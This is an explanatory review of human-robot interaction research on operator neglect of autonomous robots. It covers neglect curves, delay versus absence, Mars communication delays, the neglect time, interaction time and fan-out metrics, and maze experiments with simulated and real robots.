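# Neglect of Autonomous Agents by Human Operators: Delay, Absence and the Cost to Performance

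## What does it mean to neglect a robot, and why does a slow link count?

In human-robot interaction research, neglect is any time during which a robot or other agent gets no attention or instructions from its operator, whether the operator is busy with a second robot or has gone home. For example, a wheeled robot is neglected while it drives toward a waypoint its operator marked on a map and the operator works on something else. Many researchers also use the term when the operator stays at the controls but commands take minutes to arrive.

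Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use a simple robot to show what can happen while the user is looking away. The user gives it a compass direction and perhaps a distance. It travels that way until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. On open ground the user can look away until the next turn. But the robot may drift sideways into a tree, or an inaccurate odometer may end the leg early. In either case the robot stands idle, though nothing has broken, until the user looks back and gives it another instruction.

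Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, define neglect as human attention being elsewhere. This differs from negligence, which is a failure to take proper care, because a competent operator often neglects a robot on purpose. An operator with two robots is always neglecting one of them, since time spent on robot A is time spent neglecting robot B, as Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) point out in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*. In the online version of their survey of the field, *Live Document*, Goodrich and Schultz offer neglect as a working measure of autonomy for mobile robots, in that the longer people can leave a robot alone, the more autonomous it is. Researchers have since turned this into a measurable duration, the neglect time, and into an estimate of how many robots one person can run, the fan-out.

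### From the joystick to full autonomy

How much neglect a robot can tolerate depends on how much of the work the operator has handed over to it. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) described a system that let an operator control two small wheeled robots from one laptop over a wireless network. The operator chose how much autonomy each robot had, and the system covered most of the possible range.

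Teleoperation, the continuous remote control of a machine by a person, is at one end. The operator steers with a joystick and watches video from the robot. The robot in the 2001 system also corrected the steering to avoid obstacles, and would hit one only if the operator kept pushing, but it still needed someone at the joystick almost all the time. Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, considers pure teleoperation undesirable in many applications for this reason alone.

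With waypoints, the operator places a series of markers on the map and the robot drives from one to the next. The software treats each marker as attracting the robot and each obstacle as repelling it. The operator is free until the robot reaches the last marker.

Goal-setting is a looser mode, in which the operator marks a region as interesting or risky. The mark counts as one vote among several in the program that picks the robot's next move, so the robot keeps exploring but tends toward the goal. Goodrich and colleagues justify this mode with the maxim "an ounce of direction is worth a ton of intervention". Intervention here means human input that changes what an agent is doing after it has begun to act on its own. The mode was still a preliminary design in 2001.

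Under full autonomy, their robot could only wander and build a map of its surroundings. It could do this indefinitely without human attention, and no human input could influence it.

Other researchers divide the range more finely. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's widely used scale, which *Live Document* reproduces, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Levels five and six show why neglect matters to the choice of level. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The two may behave almost alike with an attentive operator, but if the operator has left the room, only the level-six machine will act, once the time for a veto has passed.

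### The neglect graph

Goodrich and colleagues drew the trade-off as a graph, called a neglect curve. The horizontal axis shows neglect, which they translate "loosely" into the time since the operator last attended to the robot. The vertical axis shows the robot's effectiveness, meaning both how well it does its task and how well that task fits the whole team's mission.

Performance under teleoperation starts highest, then drops almost straight down as neglect increases. Under full autonomy, it stays flat at a middling level. Waypoints lie between the two, with performance that starts below teleoperation, holds up for a while, and falls once the robot has passed the last marker. Goal-setting starts lower than waypoints but keeps some of its value under neglect, because the robot can still do some mapping.

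Because the curves cross, the best mode depends on how long the operator will be away. A joystick works best for an operator who never looks up from the screen, waypoints are better for one with a few minutes of other work, and the mode with the flat curve is best for a long enough absence. Goodrich and colleagues therefore say designers should aim to move the "knee" of the curve, where effectiveness starts to drop, as far to the right as possible.

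It is less obvious why the flat line should sit so low, and the 2001 argument conflates two claims. The first is a rule of thumb that a robot can handle a narrower range of tasks as its autonomy rises. The second is that efficiency trades off against tolerance of neglect. A robot that can only wander and draw maps will score badly on fitting the team's mission, however well it wanders, but that reflects the limits of robots at the time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) add this qualification when they redraw the graph in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, writing that full autonomy has less potential "given the current state of the art". Better software raises the line, and if it rose above the peak of the teleoperation curve on some task, an operator would no longer improve performance on that task by taking control.

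In 2001 all of this was conjecture. Goodrich and colleagues had working robots and had run some preliminary trials of the joystick mode, but they based the curves on what they expected and only outlined experiments that might confirm them. The first experiment would have a person steer a robot around the top floor of their building while counting down from 3653 by sevens, to draw attention away from the driving. Crandall and Goodrich still captioned their own version of the graph "hypothesized".

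The 2001 graph was a drawing, not a plot of measured data, but *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) presents it as the outcome of tests on four control systems, and concludes that its own theory of when agents should hand decisions to people had predicted the experimental result. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson did measure curves after the 2001 graph appeared, and found that theirs, though noisy, followed its general trend.

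### Delay as a kind of neglect

People who control machines at a distance had long struggled with another problem, the time signals take to travel. Goodrich and colleagues connected this delay to neglect. Controlling a remote robot involves a loop in which the robot sends back sensor data, the operator looks and decides, a command goes out, and the robot acts on it. A slow link lengthens this loop. An operator who turns from robot A to robot B also puts a delay into the loop with robot A, "albeit a voluntary one". If robot A then comes to a blocked corridor, it has only its own programming to go on until a human response arrives, whether the link is slow or the operator is busy.

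If neglect resembles delay, engineers can reuse the methods they already have for slow links. The standard method is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals or short plans and the machine carries them out by itself. For very short delays, it is enough to let the robot correct the operator's steering. Goodrich and colleagues propose the same progression for neglect, from assisted steering to full autonomy. Olsen and Goodrich observe that engineers working on slow links had unintentionally been designing robots that tolerate neglect.

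The analogy holds well for the robot's predicament but less well for the commands it receives. A half-second delay makes continuous steering arrive half a second late, whereas half a second of neglect leaves the robot with no steering for that time. In the Brigham Young University group's 2003 simulations, a teleoperated robot's performance fell to zero once neglect lasted longer than about half a second, because the robot stopped as soon as the operator let go of the joystick. Yet operators could drive the group's real robots over a laptop link that already had a delay of around half a second.

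The operator's state of mind also differs between delay and absence. An operator working across a delay keeps watching, and can reason forward from the old but continuous picture to where the robot probably is now. An operator who has been away has to work out what happened in the meantime. Crandall and colleagues call this period the switching interval and include it in their curves. After the operator turns back to the robot, its performance may keep falling until the operator has caught up, so the operator has to return some time before performance reaches the lowest acceptable level. A pure signal delay requires no such catching up, at least for an operator who never looked away.

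The delay to Mars depends on the positions of the planets, so it can be predicted. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated interruptions of the link as far ahead as 2049 in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. No such calculation exists for when a busy person will look back at a screen. An alarm can sometimes bring that person back early, but nothing can make a radio signal arrive sooner.

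The analogy between a slow link and neglect is therefore sound for choosing what to build into the robot, but misleading for choosing what to show the operator. A predictive display, which shows where the robot should be by now, helps an operator who is watching old data but does little for one who is not watching. A queue that lists which robots need help, like the basic one in the 2001 interface, is useful to an operator with several robots but cannot shorten the time a signal takes to reach Mars.

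Delay can also add to the time a neglected robot spends waiting. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) lists time delay in remote operation, task difficulty and interface design among the factors that affect how well a vehicle copes with neglect. If an operator looks away for a minute from a robot on a slow link, the robot waits for that minute, then while the operator catches up, and then while the new command travels.

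### Divided attention, fixed delay, intermittent link, absence

Because these differences affect what an agent should do, it helps to keep four cases apart.

In divided attention, the operator is on duty and the link works, but the operator is attending to another robot or task. This can happen today with sidewalk delivery robots. According to *Attune* (2026), a study of how robot operators direct their attention, remote operators in mature deployments either watch camera feeds continuously or manage by exception, responding when an alert comes in. Goodrich and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that management by exception suits automation whose limits people can easily notice, but that a person who is neglecting a robot notices very little. They argued that in this situation the automation must signal its limits and stop at a clearly recognizable point. Alerts meet this need only for problems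 that the robot can detect.

With a fixed delay the operator watches and sends commands throughout, and everything arrives late by an amount that stays roughly constant over a working session. The usual measure is the round-trip delay, the time from sending a command to seeing its result, apart from the time the action itself takes. Goodrich and colleagues used rounded figures and did not specify whether they meant one way or both. Recent NASA papers are more exact:

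| Link | Figure used in 2001 | Recent round-trip figures |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop to a robot nearby | about 0.5 seconds | none given |
| Earth to the space station | none given | negligible signal travel time, but up to a few seconds in the system |
| Earth to the Moon | about 5 seconds | 4 to 14 seconds for the Artemis missions |
| Earth to Mars | about 45 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes |

The space station and Mars figures come from *Why Moon and Mars?* (Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which gives the Mars delay as 4 to 24 minutes one way. The lunar range comes from *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024), which gives the longest Mars delay as 22 minutes one way. The old figure of 45 minutes therefore makes sense only as a round trip with Mars near its farthest, and the wait is much shorter when the planets are close.

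Light travels the 400,000 kilometres to the Moon and back in under three seconds, and the Apollo crews had a delay of about that length. Most of a 14-second delay must therefore come from the communication system itself.

An intermittent link is available only at certain times or drops without warning. NASA planned for about 40 minutes without contact when the crewed Artemis II spacecraft passed behind the Moon in April 2026, because the Moon would block radio signals. Interruptions at Mars last much longer. Roughly every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction, and disturbs signals that pass near it. McBrayer and colleagues count an interruption whenever Mars appears within two degrees of the Sun, and by that measure the interruptions between 2034 and 2049 last 9 to 16 days. In November 2023, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's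 Mars rovers, sent no commands to Mars for two weeks, while the spacecraft there continued to collect limited data (JPL, *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, 2023).

Interruption and delay are separate problems, and *IP in Deep Space* (Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks, 2026) lists both in its requirements for running internet protocols between planets. Engineers can trade one for the other. McBrayer and colleagues consider a relay spacecraft far to one side of the Earth that could send signals around the Sun. It would prevent the interruption at conjunction, but messages sent through it would take about five minutes longer each way.

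Absence is open-ended because nobody answers and the agent cannot predict when anyone will. The operator may be asleep, or may have forgotten that the agent is still running. A broken link can have the same effect. In January 2026, after the Mars spacecraft came out of another solar conjunction, NASA (2026) resumed its attempts to regain contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that studies the Martian atmosphere. The operators were trying to get through, but a spacecraft that receives nothing cannot detect their efforts. Engineers can load a two-week plan before a conjunction, but this silence had no end date to plan for.

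## How is a robot's tolerance of neglect measured?

The neglect graph of 2001 had no numbers on its axes. To add them, researchers needed a score for how well a robot is performing at a given moment, and a way to record how that score changes after the operator turns away and after the operator returns.

### Scoring a robot from moment to moment

Crandall and Goodrich call the score instantaneous performance. They divide the work a robot does over a short interval by the work it could have done in that interval:

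instantaneous performance = progress made / progress possible

For a robot driving through a maze, the possible progress is the distance it would cover at top speed on the best route to its goal. The simulated robots at Brigham Young University had a top speed of 30 inches per second, so a robot that got 15 inches closer to its goal in one second scored 0.5. A robot standing still scores 0, and one driving away from its goal at full speed scores −1.

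To plot the average score as a neglect curve, experimenters have to make operators look away from a robot for known lengths of time. In the group's simulations, operators attended to a robot for as long as they liked and then clicked a button. The software then locked them out of that robot for a random length of time, which they spent on arithmetic problems or on a second robot.

The curve of performance against time neglected depends on the surroundings as well as on the robot. Crandall and Goodrich rate a maze's complexity between 0 and 1 according to how many junctions it has and how cluttered it is, and they expect performance to fall faster in a more complex maze. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a field with thousands of trees gives the same curve as a small one if the trees are equally far apart. A figure for how long a robot can go without attention is therefore of little use without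 a description of the terrain.

To get a single duration from the curve, the designer chooses a threshold, the lowest acceptable performance. Neglect time (NT) is the expected time an operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below that threshold. The data do not determine the threshold, and a lower one always gives a longer neglect time.

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt failures. Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot works at full effectiveness until it stops, so its curve for any one leg of the journey is a step. The curve slopes only when averaged over many legs of different lengths. An average of half the starting performance might mean that every robot is working at half its former rate, or that half the robots have stopped. Where a stopped robot is a serious problem, Crandall and colleagues suggest a different kind of threshold, such as 90% confidence that the robot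 will not fail.

### The recovery curve and the cost of switching

A second curve, which starts when the operator returns, plots performance against the time the operator has spent on the robot. Crandall and colleagues call it the interface efficiency curve because it climbs sooner when the display and controls are good. Crandall and Goodrich's extreme example of a bad interface describes the obstacles around the robot in text, so the operator has to read the description and build a mental picture before acting.

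Interaction time (IT) is the expected time an operator must spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. It includes the switching interval, when the operator is catching up and performance may still be falling. Researchers call this lost time a switching cost.

The time an operator needs to reorient after switching to a robot is hard to measure, because the data don't show when the operator has understood the situation. Crandall and colleagues estimate it as the time until performance begins to rise substantially, and warn that the estimate may not always be accurate. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had the same problem when people supervised simulated unmanned aircraft. Their software tracked the cursor, so they knew which aircraft an operator was dealing with, but they could not tell when the operator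 had finished reorienting.

Olsen and Goodrich use the term "interaction effort" where Crandall and colleagues use "interaction time". The term covers more than time spent at the controls, since the operator must also choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan a solution and translate the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich describe interaction effort as unitless because nobody can see whether an operator is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. But they add it to neglect time in their formulas, which only makes sense if effort is also measured in time.

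Researchers use the term "neglect tolerance" in different ways. Olsen and Goodrich use it for the time until performance crosses the threshold, which Crandall and colleagues call neglect time (NT). Crandall and Goodrich use it for the whole neglect curve, and Crandall and colleagues use it for NT and interaction time (IT) together. In their review of measures for human-machine teams, *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) found other meanings, including the time a robot sits idle and the time needed to catch up.

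### From two durations to a number of robots

Three quantities follow from NT and IT:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

free time = 1 − attention demand

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Attention demand is the fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up. It is close to 1 for a robot that someone drives by joystick. Free time is the fraction left for other work.

Fan-out estimates how many robots one person can run. If a robot can go 30 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 10 seconds, the operator can serve three other robots before returning to the first, so the fan-out is four. Fan-out is also 1 divided by attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, which is a quarter in this example. The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs.

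A long neglect time does not guarantee a high fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time once it has been given a description of its surroundings and its task in formal logic. Writing that description might take so long that the operator would have less free time than before.

They also propose two ways to measure fan-out directly. One is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving, which takes many trials. The other is to give operators more robots than they can use and count how many are working acceptably at any moment. Either count can come out low for reasons unrelated to the operator. For example, a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets to reach, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way.

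When the robots differ, Crandall and colleagues replace the fan-out formula with a feasibility test. A team passes if, for every robot in it,

NT of that robot ≥ the sum of the ITs of all the other robots

Suppose robot A has an NT of 60 seconds and an IT of 10 seconds, robot B has 30 and 10, and robot C has 15 and 5. Serving A and B takes 20 seconds, but C can wait only 15, so the team fails.

However, the test assumes that the operator visits each robot once per round, and this team can be managed by visiting the robots in a different order. If the operator repeatedly goes from A to C to B and back to C, C is left alone for only 10 seconds at a time, and A and B for 20, all within their limits. Failing the test therefore rules out only schedules that visit each robot once per round.

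### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Assume that a robot's performance decays exponentially after the operator turns away, so that after t seconds it is

0.8 × exp(−t / 40)

The example also assumes that every interaction takes 10 seconds and restores the robot to 0.8. Setting the expression equal to the threshold and solving for t gives NT = 40 × ln(0.8 / threshold). The table compares two thresholds.

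| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | about 28 s | about 11.5 s |
| Attention demand | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Free time | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fan-out | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Mean performance during neglect | 0.58 | 0.70 |

An operator can only run a whole number of robots, so the choice is between three robots at the lower standard and two at the higher. Crandall and colleagues propose that the designer choose the control modes and thresholds that give the highest total performance among the teams that pass the feasibility test.

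Assuming a fixed interaction time can overstate fan-out at the lower threshold. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot left until its performance is lower may also take longer to recover. If recovery from 0.4 took 15 seconds instead of 10, fan-out would drop from 3.8 to 2.8.

The result also depends on how one counts the switching interval. Suppose the operator spends the first 3 of the 10 seconds catching up while performance continues to fall. To keep performance above 0.4, the operator must return after about 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 3.5. Counting the 3 seconds as neglect would instead give an NT of 28 seconds, an IT of 7 seconds and a fan-out of 5. Crandall and colleagues' definition is ambiguous here, because it ends neglect time when attention has returned and "performance again climbs", which happen at different moments. The lower fan-out is the right one for planning,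 since the operator cannot help another robot during those 3 seconds.

The curve might also come from robots that work steadily at 0.8 and then suddenly stop. In that case, with a threshold of 0.4, half of them will have stopped by the time the operator checks. To be 90% confident of finding a robot still running, the operator would have to return after about 4 seconds, and fan-out would be only 1.4.

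### Slow robots, dead ends and distrustful users

Olsen and Goodrich themselves raised several objections to these measures. The simplest is that a designer can increase neglect time by slowing the robot down, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help.

In the worked example, suppose the robot drives at half speed and its performance decays half as fast. Its performance still starts at 0.8 because it is measured against the new top speed. With the threshold at 0.4, neglect time doubles to about 55 seconds and fan-out rises from 3.8 to 6.5, but 6.5 robots at half speed cover less ground than 3.8 at full speed. Olsen and Goodrich add that slowing down may be sensible when the robot's job includes studying rocks and trees along the way. In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) set the speed of their simulated robots to control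 how long each can work alone.

Current progress can also mislead, because a robot that heads quickly toward its target may be driving into a dead end. Part of the problem comes from measuring distance in a straight line. Crandall and colleagues instead measure it along the shortest open route through the maze, so a robot that enters a dead end immediately scores below zero. But they could do this only because they had a complete map, and people usually send robots to explore places that don't have one.

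Operators often notice a dead end and step in before the robot's own software detects a problem, so an experimenter must decide when the period of neglect ends. Olsen and Goodrich describe two options. The experimenter can set the robot a random task and time how long it makes acceptable progress alone, which measures the robot and the task without any user. Or the experimenter can watch people use the robot and stop timing when performance drops below the threshold or the user gives a new instruction. The second method reflects how people actually use the robot, but it gives a short neglect time to a capable robot that its users do not trust.

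In response to this objection, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) revised the model in *Fan-Out Revisited*, splitting neglect time into the time a robot can manage alone and the time the operator thinks it can. Goodrich, who helped devise the original measures, is a co-author. The robot's actual ability sets the highest possible fan-out, and the actual figure falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. For instance, if the operator in the worked example returned every 10 seconds to a robot that could manage 28, fan-out would be 2 instead of 3.8. An operator who overestimates the robot returns too late and leaves it idle.

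Perkins, Sevil and Johnson built a computer game to measure the two times separately. Players direct robots that carry keys to locks, and estimate how long each robot will work before it needs attention again. In the game's second version, if a player interrupts a robot early, the software adds the time the robot would have needed to finish its planned route. The added time is an estimate, since other traffic might have forced the robot to change its route.

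In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model came closer. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports the same advantage across three experiments. These were simulated tasks, and in the first version of the game the robots moved in straight lines without obstacles, which made it unusually easy to calculate the true time a robot could manage alone.

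### Robots that wait for the operator

An operator who runs as many robots as the fan-out formula allows is busy all the time. If two robots need help at the same time, one has to wait, and a robot may wait longer if the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for this:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) is the time robots spend in a queue plus the time they spend in trouble without the operator noticing. The durations can be added only if they all cover the same stretch of work. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.4, a wait of 10 seconds per cycle reduces fan-out from 3.8 to 2.4.

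To measure such waits, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defenses. The participants worked in 30-minute sessions with one of four levels of automated help. On average, aircraft waited 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. In the busier sessions, adding these waits to the formula lowered the estimated number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help.

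The smallest reduction, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods later, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed them at that moment. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are weak evidence, but unnoticed problems accounted for too much of the waiting to be ignored.

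The corrected formula accounts for those unnoticed problems better than for queues. Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost awareness only when the operator was doing nothing else, so that time could have been spent on an aircraft. During a queue, the operator is working on another aircraft, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time, so adding the queue counts the same seconds twice. The error is small in their data because queues made up only about an eighth of the wait time they added.

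A more basic problem is that the wait depends on the number of robots. A single robot never has to queue, but adding a tenth lengthens the queue for the other nine. Waits measured with four aircraft therefore cannot show exactly how many an operator could handle. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as a more cautious upper limit rather than a prediction.

Interaction time has the same weakness. Crandall and colleagues estimate it without testing large teams, which saves a lot of work. But Olsen and Goodrich expect it to increase with team size, because the operator has more robots to search through and more situations to remember. They suspect that regaining context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

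By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* examines team size mathematically and in simulation, and concludes that the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. The result depends on how much neglect and interaction times vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. It does not overturn Cummings and Mitchell's finding, because most of the waiting they measured came from people failing to notice a problem, and serving the robots in a better order does not prevent that.

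### Which measures are still in use

Fan-out is still used as a planning tool. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used it to choose fleet sizes for a test of a mixed-reality display with which one person supervises drones inspecting buildings. They followed the version of the formula that Olsen and Wood introduced in *Fan-out*, which divides activity time by interaction time. Xu and colleagues define activity time as the average interval between the interactions each drone requires. If that interval runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, it equals NT + IT and the result matches the older formula.

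The drones in Xu and colleagues' study needed attention for three reasons: to take off again after charging, to recover from a lost satellite signal or avoid a collision, and to follow a better route. These interactions took about 5 to 51 seconds, with an average of 24.81, and each drone needed one about every 263 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.81 gives a fan-out of 10.6. The calculation needs no performance threshold, since a drone either requires an interaction or does not. But Xu and colleagues took the rates of these events from the design of their study, so the 263-second figure depends on the simulated mission as much as on the drones.

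They call 10.6 an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 drones more realistic, which is the range that six professional pilots could manage in the simulation. By the formula, an operator with ten drones would be busy 94% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse above 70%. Keeping to 70% would allow about seven drones.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, measures attention demand under another name. It estimates the share of one person's time that ten robots would take by dividing the time a person spent intervening on one robot by the time the robot ran, then multiplying by ten. The estimates range from 8.5% to 30.8% across four tasks. The study warns that these averages do not bound how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

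Other researchers measure how long robots wait for help. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways for a remote operator to help automated vehicles that have stopped at road works. It reports "neglected time", the average time a vehicle's request goes unanswered, and finds that this grows with the number of requests. Despite the similar name, this is nearly the opposite of neglect time, which measures how long a robot can do without its operator.

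Neglect tolerance itself appears more often in lists of recommended measures than in results. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* lists it among the measures of a vehicle's autonomy, but the study's driving-simulator experiment measured perceived safety, drivers' opinions, workload and how often merging succeeded.

The formulas also assume that an operator deals with one robot at a time, which is not true when a single command can go to a whole group. Perkins extends the newer fan-out model to such groups and finds that grouping makes larger teams possible but leaves the operator less able to observe and direct any one robot.

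## How quickly does performance fall when the operator turns away?

In simulated mazes at Brigham Young University, a robot steered by joystick stopped making progress almost as soon as its operator turned away. A robot that needed an instruction for each junction lost most or all of its performance within 30 seconds, while one with a list of waypoints was still making some progress after a minute. Crandall and colleagues published these results in 2005, along with tests of a real robot and of three-robot teams.

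### Three ways to drive through a maze

The 40 volunteers in the simulations were computer science or engineering undergraduates who had never driven the robots. Each completed three ten-minute sessions (120 in total) and used two of three control schemes: a joystick with obstacle avoidance, a list of waypoints (the scripted scheme), and next-turn instructions, in which the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction, such as turn left. Lockouts forced operators to neglect a robot for 5 to 30 seconds under the next-turn scheme and 10 to 60 seconds under the scripted one.

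In mazes with a complexity of 0.35 on the group's scale from 0 to 1, scripted robots still performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two schemes were at or near zero. A next-turn robot needed much more attention than a scripted one to keep its average performance at about 0.30.

A score of zero means something different under each scheme. A neglected joystick robot stands still. Crandall explains in the thesis behind the 2005 paper that a next-turn robot keeps moving at random once it has used up its instruction. Its average progress is zero because it moves away from the goal as much as toward it. The two robots look the same on a graph, but outside a simulator the moving one could do more damage.

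The scripted robots' performance rose for a few seconds after the operator left. A robot had to turn on the spot to face its first waypoint before it could make any progress, and operators often left without waiting to see it set off. Crandall takes this as a sign that they trusted it. Because scripted robots performed best after the operators had left, they seemed to peak lower than the others while operators were attending to them.

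Some of the scripted robots' later decline probably came from running out of waypoints. Crandall notes that after a long absence the robot was more likely to have reached its goal, so the operator had to plan a whole new route. Interactions took noticeably longer after 60 seconds of neglect than after 20 or 40. The scripted robots' performance curve therefore depends on the distance to their goals as well as on how well they drive, and longer routes might have delayed the decline.

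The length of an absence had less effect on the operators. At complexity 0.35, next-turn robots left alone for 10, 20 or 30 seconds performed almost equally well once the operator had been back for four or five seconds. Crandall concludes that operators relearned the robot's situation from the display rather than relying on their memory of it.

### Clutter and junctions

Complex surroundings reduced performance most under the next-turn scheme. At complexity 0.2, a neglected robot's performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 in 30 seconds. At complexity 0.6, it started at about 0.42 and fell more than twice as fast, coming close to zero after about 12 seconds.

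Performance falls faster when the route has more junctions, because a next-turn instruction only lasts until the robot has made the turn. Clutter can also make a valid instruction fail, since robots often lost their way while avoiding obstacles. Operators responded to complex mazes by spending longer on each interaction, but performance still dropped. Crandall writes that at the higher complexity levels the scheme becomes "merely an awkward teleoperation scheme".

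In simple mazes, the operator had more choice about how much time to give each robot. At complexity 0.2, a next-turn robot's average performance was highest when the operator gave it about half their time, but only slightly lower at 30%. By the fan-out formula, an operator giving each robot 30% could run three instead of two.

Scripted robots coped better with complexity because they had instructions for several junctions ahead. Their average performance was still above zero after 60 seconds at complexities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The curves for 0.4 and 0.6 were similar, and the one for 0.2 fell much more slowly. These robots sometimes failed because they could not find a way around an obstacle.

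Complexity also lowered performance when the robot had the operator's full attention. Joystick robots peaked at between 0.5 and 0.6 in mazes of complexity 0.2, but at about 0.4 in mazes of complexity 0.7, because operators had to make more turns and detours. A lower curve in a cluttered maze is therefore partly due to the maze itself, and neglect accounts for the further drop after the operator leaves.

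The complexity figures also have a weakness. Each robot estimated complexity as it drove, using two components, branching and clutter. For branching, it counted the directions in which its sonar found open space. A corridor scored 0, a T-junction 0.5 and a four-way junction 1, and the software averaged these scores over the last 800 inches of travel, giving more weight to recent ones. For clutter, the robot measured how erratically its heading, speed and sonar readings changed. The software then added the two components, weighted to count about equally.

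Crandall found that performance during interactions hardly changed across the middle of this scale, and in places rose with complexity. The expected decline was clearer when he plotted the results against clutter alone. Branching alone had little visible effect on scripted robots while operators were attending to them. He kept both components because junctions make navigation harder, but he acknowledged that a weighted sum was an imperfect measure.

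Some of the link between clutter and poor performance may also come from how clutter is measured. A robot that keeps turning and changing speed will register more clutter and make less progress, whatever caused the trouble. The group's later tests avoided this circularity by sorting the worlds into levels of complexity in advance.

The curves also average over a lot of variation. In mazes of complexity 0.25, a joystick robot that had received ten seconds of attention still performed below 0.2 about 30% of the time, often because it was turning or going around an obstacle.

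Crandall also tested how well a small study could reproduce the curves. With only three participants per scheme, the results usually stayed within 0.2 of the originals. That is accurate enough to rank the schemes but not to set a neglect time. If the next-turn robot's fall from 0.6 to 0.15 in 30 seconds was exponential, a threshold of 0.3 would give a neglect time of 15 seconds. If the whole curve were 0.2 too low or too high, the estimate would be about 4 seconds or about 39.

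### A real robot in a condemned building

Crandall and colleagues repeated the test in a condemned building with a real robot, a Pioneer II with a camera, sonar and a laser range-finder. They added boxes to make a simple layout and a more complex one. Eight college students experienced with the robot drove it under the next-turn and scripted schemes, and played Tetris while neglecting it.

In the simulator, the scripted scheme was better than next-turn instructions in almost every respect. In the building, next-turn instructions produced higher peak performance, but that performance decayed much faster under neglect, and the scripted scheme still needed less attention.

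Crandall and colleagues attribute most of this difference to localization, the robot's estimate of its own position. The estimate was imprecise, so a waypoint the operator placed on the map did not always correspond to the same spot in the robot's coordinates. An instruction to turn left at the next junction does not depend on those coordinates. The scripted scheme tolerated neglect because the operator could specify a long route in advance, but an error in the position estimate could spoil the whole route.

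Crandall had already shown in his thesis that the simulator made driving easier. He asked people to drive a robot around the top floor of the university's computer science department while solving arithmetic problems, and then ran the same test in simulation. With a plain joystick, drivers reached 63% of the best possible performance in the building and 84% in the simulator. When the robot helped avoid obstacles, they reached 85% and 93%. Only four people drove the real robot and seven the simulated one, but on average they performed better with the assisted joystick in both tests.

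The simulated robots had no noise in their sensors or movements, and their commands arrived with less delay. Crandall thought the simulator was adequate for showing trends, but warned against applying its actual curves to the real world.

### Predicting how a team will perform

If these curves describe a robot well, they should predict what happens when one person runs several robots. To test this, Crandall and colleagues measured curves for 13 people who used either next-turn instructions or a region-of-interest scheme, in which the operator marks a destination and the robot plans its own route. The volunteers, aged 13 to over 50, were more varied than the students in the earlier tests.

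Each of the 24 people in a second group ran a team of three simulated robots until the team had collected nine goals. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003), the first account of the experiment, gives the number of people as 23. The teams used every possible mix of the two schemes, in worlds with a low, medium or high number of dead ends.

The predictions were close to the actual times in most cases, although Crandall and colleagues caution that the data were not statistically significant. The model also ranked the teams in almost the right order, so a designer could have used it to choose between them. It greatly overestimated the times for teams with two or three next-turn robots in complex worlds.

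In those worlds, a next-turn robot could manage alone so briefly that the operator could not serve the other two and get back to it in time. Under the model, a third robot would therefore add nothing. But in the model each robot had its own job, while in the experiment any robot could collect any of the three goals on the map. Whenever a robot collected one, another appeared elsewhere.

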